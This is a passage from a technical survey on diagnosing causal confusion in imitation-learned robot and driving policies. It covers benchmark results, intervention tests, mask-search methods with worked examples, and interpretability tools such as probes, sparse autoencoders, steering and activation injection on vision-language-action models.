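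The highest figure on LIBERO-Plus in late 2026 is 99.6%, which Guo and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. This figure covers a single task, putting a mug into a microwave, with changes to the camera and the robot's starting pose, so it is not comparable with the totals in the table. Guo and colleagues selected variants on which π0.5 did worst. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.8% of its attempts at first, and the rate rose after an operator corrected some failures and a program wrote the corrections into the model's prompt. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on all of standard LIBERO without perception or planning tools, and measured 49.3% at medium reasoning effort and 80.6% at maximum effort. Unlike the policies above, GPT-6 Astra reasons about each scene and chooses target positions for the gripper instead of imitating the LIBERO demonstrations.

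### How a test can mislead

An edit may produce an image unlike anything in training. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell to nearly zero, but any policy would fail to pick up an object that isn't visible. Subtler edits can also disrupt a sound policy, for instance by leaving an object without a shadow. One sign of disruption is that the robot freezes or jitters instead of performing a familiar action. Another is that an irrelevant edit of the same size, such as recoloring a patch of wall, changes the actions just as much.

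The changed task may also be impossible. In the tests that moved the target 35 cm, Singh and Kanjilal found that half the episodes had no solution, mostly because the object was out of reach or the basket had fallen outside the table. Excluding those episodes raised their own policy's success from 44.5% to 83% along one axis of the table, while π0.5 stayed at zero. A person or a planning program can try the changed scene first to check that it is solvable.

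Some cues can't be changed separately, such as a car's speedometer reading and the movement in its video. In the PlanT 2.0 tests, turning the car also turned every object relative to it. A typical sign of overlapping cues is that removing an input has no effect but contradicting it has a large one. Singh and Kanjilal demonstrated this with the list of object positions. When they removed the list, their policy still succeeded in 96.5% of episodes in the usual layouts, the same rate as with the list. When they instead gave each object another object's position and left the camera images unchanged, success fell to 21.5%. The policy followed the list when it was available but could manage without it, since training had sometimes hidden it. The large effect was desirable here because object positions are a proper reason to act.

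A developer who suspects overlapping cues can change all of them together and then each one alone. The combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. Fei and colleagues combined pairs of changes over 2,000 trials and found that success was consistently lower than expected from the single changes. When there are too many combinations to try by hand, an automated search over sets of inputs is more practical.

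Single-frame tests can also mislead about how much a cue matters in closed loop. Some effects vanish because the policy steers slightly wrong in one frame and corrects itself in the next. Other effects grow. For example, if someone switches on the brake light for a single frame, the light rule makes the car brake, which keeps the light on, so the car stays stopped permanently.

PlanT 2.0's early braking grew in a similar way. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car at a moment that depends on the policy's speed. The policy recognized the layout of parked cars and slowed down before anything moved, which looks like caution in a single frame. But slowing down delayed the moment when the other car pulled out, so the policy's car got closer to the still-parked car than the expert ever had. The policy then planned to drive on at 36 km/h and hit the other car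 as it pulled out.

To see whether a cue's effect vanishes or grows, a developer can change the cue for one frame, restore it, and plot how far the rollout drifts from an unaltered one. If the difference persists after the cue is restored, feedback is sustaining it.

Too few trials can hide a real effect or suggest a false one. With 10 rollouts per cell instead of 50, the intervals in the tray example would be about ±0.19, and the target's effect of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Halving an interval takes four times as many rollouts. Singh and Kanjilal scored the same trained policy at 96.5% on rearranged scenes with 20 starting states per task and at 94% with 50. A score that improves as the change gets stronger may be a warning sign. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the policy GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 72.0%, 78.5% and 81.5% of tests at three increasing levels of distracting objects. Chance could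 produce this pattern, and so could a scale that doesn't match how difficult the tests are for the policy. As the camera moved further, the same policy's success rate fell from 63% to 46% and then 29%.

Running both versions from the same starting states makes better use of each rollout, because only the pairs with different outcomes matter. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used this method to compare policies on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Under camera changes, one new policy solved 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and the baseline solved 9 that the new policy failed. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to succeed where the other failed, and a 71 to 9 split would be very unlikely. For a second pair of policies, the split was 31 to 28, which could easily happen by chance. The same count can be used to compare one policy's results with a red tray and a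 blue one.

More rollouts make the result more certain only for the tested network. Reliance on a cue can vary between random seeds, so a claim about the training method requires testing several networks trained with different seeds.

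## Searching over many cues when there is no single suspect

Sometimes a developer suspects a dozen cues, or none in particular. Testing cues one at a time takes many rollouts and can miss those that substitute for one another. Testing every combination is rarely possible because n inputs have 2ⁿ possible subsets, which is about a billion for thirty inputs. De Haan and colleagues proposed training one network to work with any set of inputs, then searching for a good set using relatively few rollouts.

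### One network for every set of inputs

The method writes each hypothesis about the expert's reasons as a mask G, a row of n ones and zeros. A one means that the input is a cause of the expert's action and the policy may use it. A zero hides the input. For each training example, the computer draws a random mask, sets the hidden inputs to zero, and gives the network both the result and the mask:

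π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the observation, ⊙ multiplies it by the mask entry by entry, and f is the network. Without the mask as an input, the network couldn't distinguish a hidden input from a real reading of zero. Training minimizes the average imitation error over all masks, so one network replaces 2ⁿ separate policies.

Since the demonstrations alone can't separate causes from cues, de Haan and colleagues score the masks by intervention. If the task has a reward, the search runs the policy:

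1. Give every input a weight of zero, which makes all masks equally likely.
2. Draw a mask, keeping inputs with higher weights more often.
3. Run the policy once with that mask and record the return, which is the total reward for the rollout.
4. Using all rollouts so far, fit a linear model that predicts the return as a constant plus the weights of the inputs kept.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the inputs whose weights are positive.

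For thirty inputs, the linear model has only 31 numbers to estimate, instead of a billion separate returns.

If there is no reward but an expert can answer questions, the search works differently:

1. Run the policy under random masks and record the situations it gets into.
2. In each situation, measure how much the actions differ between masks.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the situations with the most disagreement.
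4. Score masks by how well their actions match the answers, and fit the same kind of linear model.

In the braking example, suppose a pedestrian is in the road. If the brake light is on, a policy that sees only the pedestrian and one that sees only the light both brake, so the expert's answer would not separate them. If the light is off, only the policy that sees the pedestrian brakes, and a single answer favors it. Because the search queries the expert on states where the policies disagree, it needs far fewer answers than DAgger.

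### A three-input example

Suppose a car must rock its way up a hill and loses one point per time step until it reaches the top, for at most 200 steps. The policy can use the car's position, its velocity and the previous action. Keeping or hiding each of these three cues gives only eight masks, so the developer can try them all.

| Mask (position, velocity, previous action) | Return (invented data) |
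|---|---|
| 000 | −200 |
| 100 | −200 |
| 010 | −160 |
| 110 | −120 |
| 001 | −200 |
| 101 | −200 |
| 011 | −190 |
| 111 | −180 |

The effect of an input is the average return of the four masks that keep it minus the average of the four that hide it:

- Position: −175 − (−187.5) = +12.5
- Velocity: −162.5 − (−200) = +37.5
- Previous action: −192.5 − (−170) = −22.5

The search keeps position and velocity and drops the previous action, which gives the mask 110 and the best return in the table.

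In a larger problem, the search would use these weights to choose its next rollouts. It would keep each input with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w/τ)), where w is the input's weight and τ controls how much the search explores. With τ = 10, it would keep position 78% of the time, velocity 98% and the previous action 10%. About 69% of the next rollouts would use the mask 110.

### When separate effects mislead

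The linear model assumes that each input helps or harms by the same amount regardless of which other inputs the policy has. This is false in the example, where position adds 40 points if the policy has velocity but not the previous action, and nothing if the policy lacks velocity. The search needs only the sign of each input's effect, though, and the model still gets the signs right.

When cues are redundant, the search can find harmful ones that testing inputs one at a time would miss. Suppose a speedometer and the motion in a video both show that the car has stopped. A driving policy scores −180 if it has either cue or both, and −120 if it has neither. Hiding just one cue from the full policy doesn't change the score, so a developer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was harmful. Across all four combinations, each cue lowers the score by 30 on average, so the search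 drops both.

In other cases, redundant cues mislead the search. Suppose the hill-climbing policy always sees its position and can also see its current speed, its speed a moment earlier, or both. Either speed alone is useful, but the difference between them reveals the last push, which is the spurious cue.

| Speeds available | Return (invented data) |
|---|---|
| Neither | −200 |
| Current | −120 |
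| Earlier | −130 |
| Both | −180 |

The effects are +15 for the current speed and +5 for the earlier one, so the linear model keeps both and the policy scores −180. A developer can catch this mistake by running the policy with the chosen mask and comparing its return with the linear model's prediction, here −147.5. A large shortfall suggests that some inputs interact, and the developer can then add a term for each suspicious pair.

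Running fewer rollouts makes such mistakes more likely. Rocke's lecture notes *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025) describe a planned experiment on floor wax that varied five ingredients in 8 runs instead of the usual 32. With so few runs, the experiment could not separate each ingredient's own effect from the joint effect of one or two pairs of other ingredients. The same can happen with masks. If the developer in the three-input example had tried only 100, 010, 001 and 111, the effect of position would have come out as −10, and the search would have dropped an input the policy needs. The other four masks give the right answer.

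### Results on simple tasks and Atari games

De Haan and colleagues tested the search in 2019 on tasks where they had planted the previous action as a cue. On MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, running the policy for tens of episodes was enough to find the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. They compared this with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. That method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper, but the planted cue did not noticeably harm it, so a developer with a fast simulator could use it without searching for the cue.

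Expert queries also identified the right causes on both tasks. DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The team also trained a network with random masks but let it use every input when it acted. That helped on both tasks, but much less than choosing a mask.

A game screen doesn't come as a list of separate inputs, so for Atari the team first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Its training encourages each number to describe a separate feature of the scene. The list had 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Using these lists lowered performance somewhat even without a planted cue. With the cue, the search performed as well on Pong and UpNDown as a policy that used the same kind of list but was trained without the cue. On Enduro,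 it performed better than the confused policy.

In Pong, the team also checked what the search had dropped by replacing the numbers marked as irrelevant with random values and reconstructing the image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, but the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable.

Expert queries did not work on Atari. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. A policy can agree with the expert on most frames and still miss the ball on the few that matter.

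In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) later had less success with the method when they rebuilt it for 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the method's median score without any search rollouts was 36.2%, compared with 44.1% for plain behavior cloning. Adding 100 episodes of search in six of the games improved its performance only slightly. The method's public code covered only MountainCar, so differences in the rebuilt version may explain some of the gap. Park and colleagues also found that a policy using the encoded images did no better than chance until they trained the encoder to predict actions as well, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the encoder.

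### Inputs that mix causes and cues

A mask can remove a cue without affecting others only if that cue has its own input. Suppose a policy receives two numbers, pedestrian + light and pedestrian − light. It can work out whether the light is on from the two together, and masking either one leaves a number that still depends on the light. Masking both removes the information about the pedestrian too.

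De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by rotating the three inputs so that each became a blend of position, velocity and previous action. After 30 episodes of running the policy, the search reached a reward of −137 with the original inputs and −145 with the blended ones. After 20 expert queries, the rewards were −140 and −165, respectively.

Each input in a learned image code may mix several cues. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separating the factors behind unlabeled data is impossible without assumptions built into the model and the data. In experiments, they also could not reliably identify well-separated codes without some form of supervision. A developer is therefore better off with inputs that already have separate meanings, such as sensor readings or a list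 of detected objects.

### Varying only the starting state

Running a policy under many bad masks can be dangerous, and many tasks have no reward. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues avoid both problems by using only the ability to choose how each demonstration starts. The expert performs the task from many randomly chosen starting states, and the developer records the true state at the start of each demonstration. For each input, the method then looks for a state variable that passes two tests:

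1. Its starting value is statistically related to the first reading of the input.
2. Its starting value is also related to one of the expert's actions in the next H steps, where H is the longest the expert should take to react.

If no state variable passes both tests, the method masks the input. It detects relations with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that ranges from −0.5 to 1 and is above zero when two quantities depend on each other. The developer sets the threshold slightly above zero because learned inputs are never perfectly independent.

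In the braking example, an engineer might toss a coin before each drive to decide whether a pedestrian is in the road. The coin affects both the camera's view of the pedestrian and the expert's braking, so the method keeps the camera input. The brake light's first reading reflects what happened before the drive began and is unrelated to the coin, so the method masks the light. The method uses only the first reading because later in the drive the light would be related to almost everything.

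Pfrommer and colleagues call the method conservative because it does not mask inputs the expert uses, though it may leave spurious cues in place. Their proof holds as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. It assumes that the expert responds only to information about the true state, reacts within H steps, and follows the same causes at every time step. It also assumes that the starting states cover every possibility. Under these conditions, random starts never make the method keep a cue it would have masked with ordinary starts, and in some systems they let it mask more.

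The method can remove a brake light, but it would leave in some important cues, including the speed cue behind the inertia problem. A car's speed is part of its true state and affects when the expert brakes, so a speedometer reading passes both tests even if the policy misuses it.

The experiments used images of CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Reacher, a two-jointed arm. A colored mark in the corner of each image showed the previous action. On CartPole, the image code had three numbers, and the method masked only the one that described the mark. On Reacher, the method did not perform as well as covering the mark by hand, probably because the image code had not fully separated the mark from the arm. The statistical tests take only milliseconds for a thousand demonstrations, so most of the work is collecting demonstrations from random starts.

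### Robot arms and large image codes

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied de Haan's search to a modern robot policy, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of movements at once. The team called their version Causal-ACT. In a simulator, a two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table with the same colors and positions in every demonstration. The team removed these six cubes for the test.

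| Policy, tested without the extra cubes | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 91% | 82% | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, mask found by search | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| ACT, demonstrations with varied extra cubes | 100% | 98% | 91% |

Each figure averages three training runs with 50 rollouts each. The paper's text gives 88% as Causal-ACT's success rate, but its tables show that this is how often the robot touched the cube. With the extra cubes, Causal-ACT passed the cube on in 96% of rollouts and ACT in 89%.

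Random masking alone raised success from 23% to 48%, and the search raised it to 82%. The policy failed when nothing was masked, probably because it had almost never seen a complete input in training. Demonstrations with one to six extra cubes in varied places worked better than the search, but only if scenes with few cubes were common enough. Success was 34% when every demonstration had six extra cubes.

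It is harder to tell whether the search found any causes. The image code has 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 entries, but the search used only 50 rollouts. Infinitely many sets of weights fit 50 returns equally well, so a positive weight is little evidence that an entry matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot try every mask and needs a better way to choose which ones to try.

The extra cubes also make a poor spurious cue. They never changed, so they were almost useless for predicting the expert's next action, except perhaps when an arm covered one of them. ACT may have failed because the empty table looked unfamiliar, which is a different fault from relying on the cubes to choose an action. Chen and colleagues also do not specify where the search rollouts took place. This matters because, if the extra cubes were still there, a mask that kept them would not have hurt the policy's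 performance.

Chen and colleagues argue that the inputs don't need to be separate. They prove that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its causes even when the inputs influence one another. But a mask still can't split an input that contains both a cause and a cue, which was the difficulty with the blended MountainCar inputs.

A newer approach is meant to select the causes during training, without search rollouts. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which predict both the robot's actions and the next camera images from a shared internal description of the scene. Choosing an action usually requires only a few parts of that scene, although predicting images requires all of it. The team proved that if a model fits the demonstrations exactly and its actions depend on as few internal variables as possible, those variables contain all of the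 expert's causes and nothing else. The proof also requires the data to cover every combination of values, which real demonstrations rarely do. When the fit is imperfect, preferring fewer variables could favor a brake light, because that one signal can substitute for everything the driver was watching.

In simulated kitchen tasks, this method nearly doubled average success. On a real robot stacking cubes, it succeeded in more than half of 50 trials, while the unmodified model succeeded in fewer than half. On its four best kitchen tasks, success was 71.3% with the full image, 60.3% with only the image parts the method had selected, and 24.5% with the same number of randomly chosen parts. The selected parts evidently contain much of the information needed for the task. However, the standard version of the policy can still use the rest of the image, and the robot experiments did not include a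 known spurious cue to reject.

### When a search is worth its cost

A search uses each rollout to learn about every input at once. If the linear model is adequate and each input is hidden in half of N rollouts, the standard error of an effect is about 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread of returns around the model's predictions. With σ = 30 and N = 50, the 95% margin is about ±17 points for any number of inputs far below 50. In the three-input example, 50 rollouts would be enough to detect the effects of velocity (+37.5) and the previous action (−22.5), but not the effect of position (+12.5).

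Training is usually the more demanding step. An ordinary policy wasn't trained with hidden inputs, so the developer must train a new one with random masks, which takes a lot of compute for a large vision-language-action model. The search then finds inputs that are enough for the new policy to do well. It doesn't show which cue the original policy relied on, so the developer still has to test the suspected cue on that policy.

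Other methods can shorten the list of suspects without retraining. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) describes one that uses a vision-language model to identify which parts of an image are irrelevant to the task, adds noise to each part, and measures how much the robot's action changes. It needs no separate rollout for each part, but it can't find a cue that isn't a part of the image, such as the camera's position. For tests on a real robot, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proposes a statistical model that predicts performance in untried scenes and uses the uncertainty in its predictions to choose which scene to test next.

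When a developer has only two or three plausible suspects, testing them by hand takes less work than a search and gives a clearer answer. A search makes more sense when the policy has perhaps five to fifty inputs with separate meanings, and the developer has a simulator in which failures do no harm and a reward that reflects the task. For a policy that uses raw images, the developer can mask whole groups of inputs, such as the speed reading, the earlier frames, the route and each camera. Five groups allow only 32 masks, so the developer can try them all and see directly which groups interact.

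## Tracing the cue inside the network

Changing an input shows whether it affects the policy's behavior, but two different faults can produce the same response to the change. When Grant and colleagues moved a basket by five centimeters, the robot dropped its can of soup on the floor. The network may have failed to detect the move, or it may have detected the basket's new position and still produced the movement it had learned for the old one. Better vision would fix the problem only in the first case.

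If the basket is always in the same place in the demonstrations, "go to the basket" and "go to where the basket was" lead to the same actions, so the demonstrations can't show which one the policy learned. The two could still be different computations inside the network. Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders describe the network's activity, but steering and activation injection give stronger evidence of what the policy uses because they change that activity.

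A network computes in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its activations. Vision-language-action models usually keep a separate list of activations for each token, which can be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a step of the upcoming movement. Many recent models combine a vision-language backbone, which processes the images and the instruction, with an action expert, which produces the movements.

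### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map colors each part of an image by how much it affects the policy's output. Some methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and others blur one patch at a time and measure how the output changes. An attention map shows how much weight the network gives each token when it combines them. Both maps need only a single image and no rollout, so they can suggest candidate cues with little compute.

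Saliency and attention maps are poor evidence on their own. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps reflected edges in the image more than anything the network had learned. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights often gave a text classifier nearly the same prediction.

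Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested saliency maps on game-playing policies in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. In the Atari game Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. Researchers had seen bright patches near the tunnel on saliency maps and concluded that a policy was aiming for it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the bright patch did not reliably move with it. They recommend using the maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations by changing the game.

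Even a perfectly accurate map would not explain the dropped soup, because a policy could depend on the basket's pixels either to steer toward the basket or only to recognize the task before making a fixed movement.

### Probes

A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a fact from a layer's activations h, usually as a weighted sum w·h + b. If the probe is accurate on new episodes, the layer contains that fact in an easily readable form, but the policy may not use it. Grant and colleagues could tell from the late layers of each model, with over 99% accuracy, whether the instruction was correct, empty or altered in some other way. Yet the models often behaved much the same whatever the instruction was. Likewise, a probe could detect the brake light from the activations of a driving policy whose actions don't depend on it, because the light is in the image.

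A comparison with an untrained network shows how much a probe can recover from the input alone. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) probed a version of π0.5 that ran a real robot arm. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes scored 0.998 on the trained backbone and 0.87 on an untrained copy, which still received the image and the joint readings. On the action expert, they scored at least 0.997 when it was trained and 0.51 when it was untrained.

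Probes also help in choosing where to intervene. Grant and colleagues' probes identified the task's goal in π0.5's backbone with 56.4% accuracy at the first layer and 76.4% at a later one. In the action expert, accuracy stayed between about 63% and 66%. This suggests that the backbone computes the goal, although the later layer's accuracy is only about ten points above the action expert's.

### Sparse autoencoders

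A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a network represents more things than a layer has numbers, and each number mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_m u_m

Each u is a direction of length 1, each α is zero or positive and measures how strongly that feature is on, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

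L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m).

The squared distance penalizes a poor reconstruction, the sum penalizes heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly as 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1), at a cost of 7λ, or as 5·(0.6, 0.8), at a cost of 5λ. It prefers the single feature. If the network produces multiples of (3, 4) whenever the gripper nears a bowl, that feature comes to stand for being near a bowl. (Grant and colleagues use a variant that keeps the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.)

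Features come without names. Usually a person looks at the moments when a feature is most active and works out what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues use a fixed rule instead, as part of a method called MIND. They list concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next", and label every recorded frame automatically. A feature gets a concept's name if it passes two thresholds:

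- **Precision:** the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature fires.
- **Recall:** the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true.

For example, suppose the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames, and a feature fires in 200 frames, 190 of which are among those 1,000. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 19%, so the feature is named for that event. The name must then meet the same thresholds on episodes that weren't used to choose it. On OpenVLA, no individual neuron had a name that passed this second test, and neither did any feature from an untrained copy of the policy.

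Because the recall threshold is low, a feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it is inactive 95% of the time that the bowl is in the gripper. Its inactivity is therefore weak evidence that the policy failed to register a grasp.

A developer could add a suspected cue, such as "white background", to the list alongside "book on top". But if the cue and the real cause always coincide in the recordings, a feature that follows one will pass the thresholds for both. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual location vary together in every learned feature. The developer therefore has to name features using scenes where the cue and the cause appear separately, such as those from an input test.

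### A close reconstruction can still ruin the policy

One way to check an autoencoder is to put its reconstruction back into the network and see whether the robot can still complete its tasks. Grant and colleagues did this with π0.5, which uses 50 action tokens to plan its movements. When the autoencoder rebuilt each token separately, average success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 81.3%. When a different autoencoder averaged the 50 tokens and wrote the same result back to all of them, success fell to 3.3%, even though its reconstruction error was at most 5%. Averaging had erased the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

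The damage depends on the model and on how the autoencoder's output is put back into the network. SmolVLA's success was about the same with either autoencoder. For three other models, the team kept the original activations and added only the autoencoder's edit, which restored most or all of the success lost to averaging. They have no such result for π0.5.

### Memorized scenes or general concepts

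In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) concluded that most features in these policies are memorized. They call a feature memorized if it stays on through much of an episode but only in one or two scenes, and general if it fires in short bursts at the same kind of event across many episodes. They labeled 15 features of each kind by hand for each dataset, then fitted a classifier to sort the rest.

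| Policy and data | Features | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (real robots) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, one group of LIBERO tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

If these shares are right, most of the policies' features recognize particular scenes, which would make shortcuts easy to learn. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the result depends on how Swann and colleagues built the autoencoder and chose the names. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame into one vector, partly because storing every token from one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. Most of the tokens are image patches, so the average may reflect the general look of the scene more than the few patches that show the gripper. MIND treats each token separately and uses a dictionary four times as wide as the layer, while the dictionary Swann and colleagues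 used for π0.5 is the same width as the layer.

Grant's reconstruction tests give some support to the concern about averaging. The robot never succeeded with averaged reconstructions at layers 0 to 12 of π0.5's backbone, but it kept 60–85% success with them at the last four layers. Much of Swann's analysis uses layer 5.

The classifier also has a bias against some general features. For LIBERO, it calculates

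P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where σ converts any number into a probability, o is how many times the feature switches on per episode, c is the share of episodes in which it appears, a is its average strength, and r is the relative length of each burst. Swann and colleagues describe a feature that appears at the start of 73% of episodes, whatever the task, apparently because the arm is in its home position. Its values are o = 1.00, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and r = 0.127, which give a probability of 27%, so the classifier calls it memorized. If it switched on twice per episode, the probability would be 70%. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount general features for this reason.

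They fitted a separate classifier for DROID, which would give the same four values a probability of 64%. The lower share of memorized features on DROID may therefore come partly from a different decision boundary, not only from more varied data. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) keeps Swann's four measures and adds three more.

MIND's counts do not show that most features are general. On OpenVLA, depending on the group of tasks, 15 to 31 features kept a label for a decision when tested on new starting states, and 13 to 28 kept a label for a state of the robot or scene. That is at most 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.4%, about the same share that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The unlabeled features aren't necessarily memorized, since they may track something that was not on the list of concepts. On π0.5, far more features received labels, with 4,425 of them covering 31 concepts. The two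 teams agree that general features exist. Applying their definitions of a general feature to the same autoencoder would show how much they disagree about the rest.

### Steering

Steering adds a feature's direction v to the activations y while the policy runs, giving y + αv, where α sets the strength. If the feature has the role its label describes, the robot's behavior should change to match. Swann and colleagues steered a feature of π0.5 that was normally active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. The simulated robot approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. Steering a feature linked to carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. However, many features with equally clear activation patterns had little or no predictable effect.

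Ahmed and colleagues tested steering more systematically by clamping a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts, such as moving up or to one side. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features, or adding a random direction of equal size, never raised that share by more than 8 percentage points. The tests used a task absent from the autoencoder's training data, with six to eight starting states for each group of tasks.

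In the same test on π0.5, the arm moved the wrong way. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while the share was 48% when random features were clamped. Probes trained to predict the same movement also pointed in the wrong direction. A feature can therefore predict an action well and still push the policy away from it, so a developer needs to measure the feature's effect and not rely on its name alone.

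Removing a feature gives weaker evidence than using it to move the robot in a predicted way. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Grant and colleagues report that suppressing features linked to events reduced the success of OpenVLA and π0.5, but almost any disruption can make a robot fail. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. When Grant and colleagues removed single features, 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations showed no change, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same concept.

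### Explaining an early grasp

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. MIND is meant to distinguish these explanations by tracking which named features are on. If the feature for "gripper closes next" is on and the one for "gripper near bowl" is off, MIND reports an early decision to close.

In one simulated OpenVLA attempt, MIND raised an alarm at step 66, which was 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl had activated. Another 32% came from features that are active in every ordinary frame and so explain little. A language model summarized the record, writing that the policy had decided to close the gripper five times.

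The features detect failures well. On 77 failed and 88 successful simulated π0.5 episodes, MIND's AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the raw activations, a difference well within the margin of error. MIND's false alarm rate was also lower (3% against 6%), but among 88 successes that is only two or three episodes. MIND's advantage is that its alarm comes with a list of concepts.

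The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. On OpenVLA, the note gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. A diagnosis of "early closure" also depends partly on a feature being inactive, and that feature may have low recall. Ahmed and colleagues clamped only features for decisions, not those for states such as being near the bowl. A developer could test the explanation by suppressing the closing feature until the gripper reaches the bowl. If the grasp then succeeds, the policy was probably closing too early.

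### Activation injection

Injection replaces a layer's entire activity instead of changing one feature. Grant and colleagues first recorded π0.5's activations during a successful rollout of task A. They then started the policy on task B in a different scene and overwrote its activations at every step t:

H_t^(B,ℓ) ← H_t^(A,ℓ), for each chosen layer ℓ.

H is the layer's activity across the action tokens. If the recorded activity represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the policy might look for a suitable object in the new scene, but if it represented a particular movement, the arm would follow the path from task A. In 1,968 simulated episodes, the policy followed task A's path 99.6% of the time and completed task B only 2.6% of the time.

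The score compares the direction of the injected policy's action with the actions recorded for each task. An episode counts as following task A if cos(injected, A) is greater than cos(injected, B), and the main results leave out near-ties. That choice matters for some of the other models:

| Model | Followed the injected task, without near-ties | With near-ties | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
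| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

The X-VLA and GR00T figures with near-ties are based on the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded action, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The effect is clearly strongest in π0.5.

Injected activity is unusual for the network. At one of the two layers, only 0.4% of the injected samples fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. To test whether this alone caused the result, Grant and colleagues injected random directions of the same strength, which were at least as far from normal. The policy then followed task A about half the time, as expected by chance. The effect also grew with the share of recorded activity mixed into the live activity. The policy followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes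 when the share was a quarter and in 34 of 35 when it was half.

The policy could score high without repeating task A step by step. When the team shuffled the recorded steps, 87% of episodes still counted as following task A. Comparing whole paths is a stricter test, and by that measure the injected path was closer to task A in 90.7% of 270 episodes in one group of tasks and 86.4% of 44 in another. It was closer in only 45.8% of 24 long tasks, where injection often cut the rollout short.

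### The real arm and the moved object

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e robot arm, with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. They injected activity from a block-stacking task while instructing the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl. The arm reached for the blocks in all 26 rollouts. When they swapped the two tasks, it performed the toy task in 18 of 26 rollouts, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection, the arm never performed the other task.

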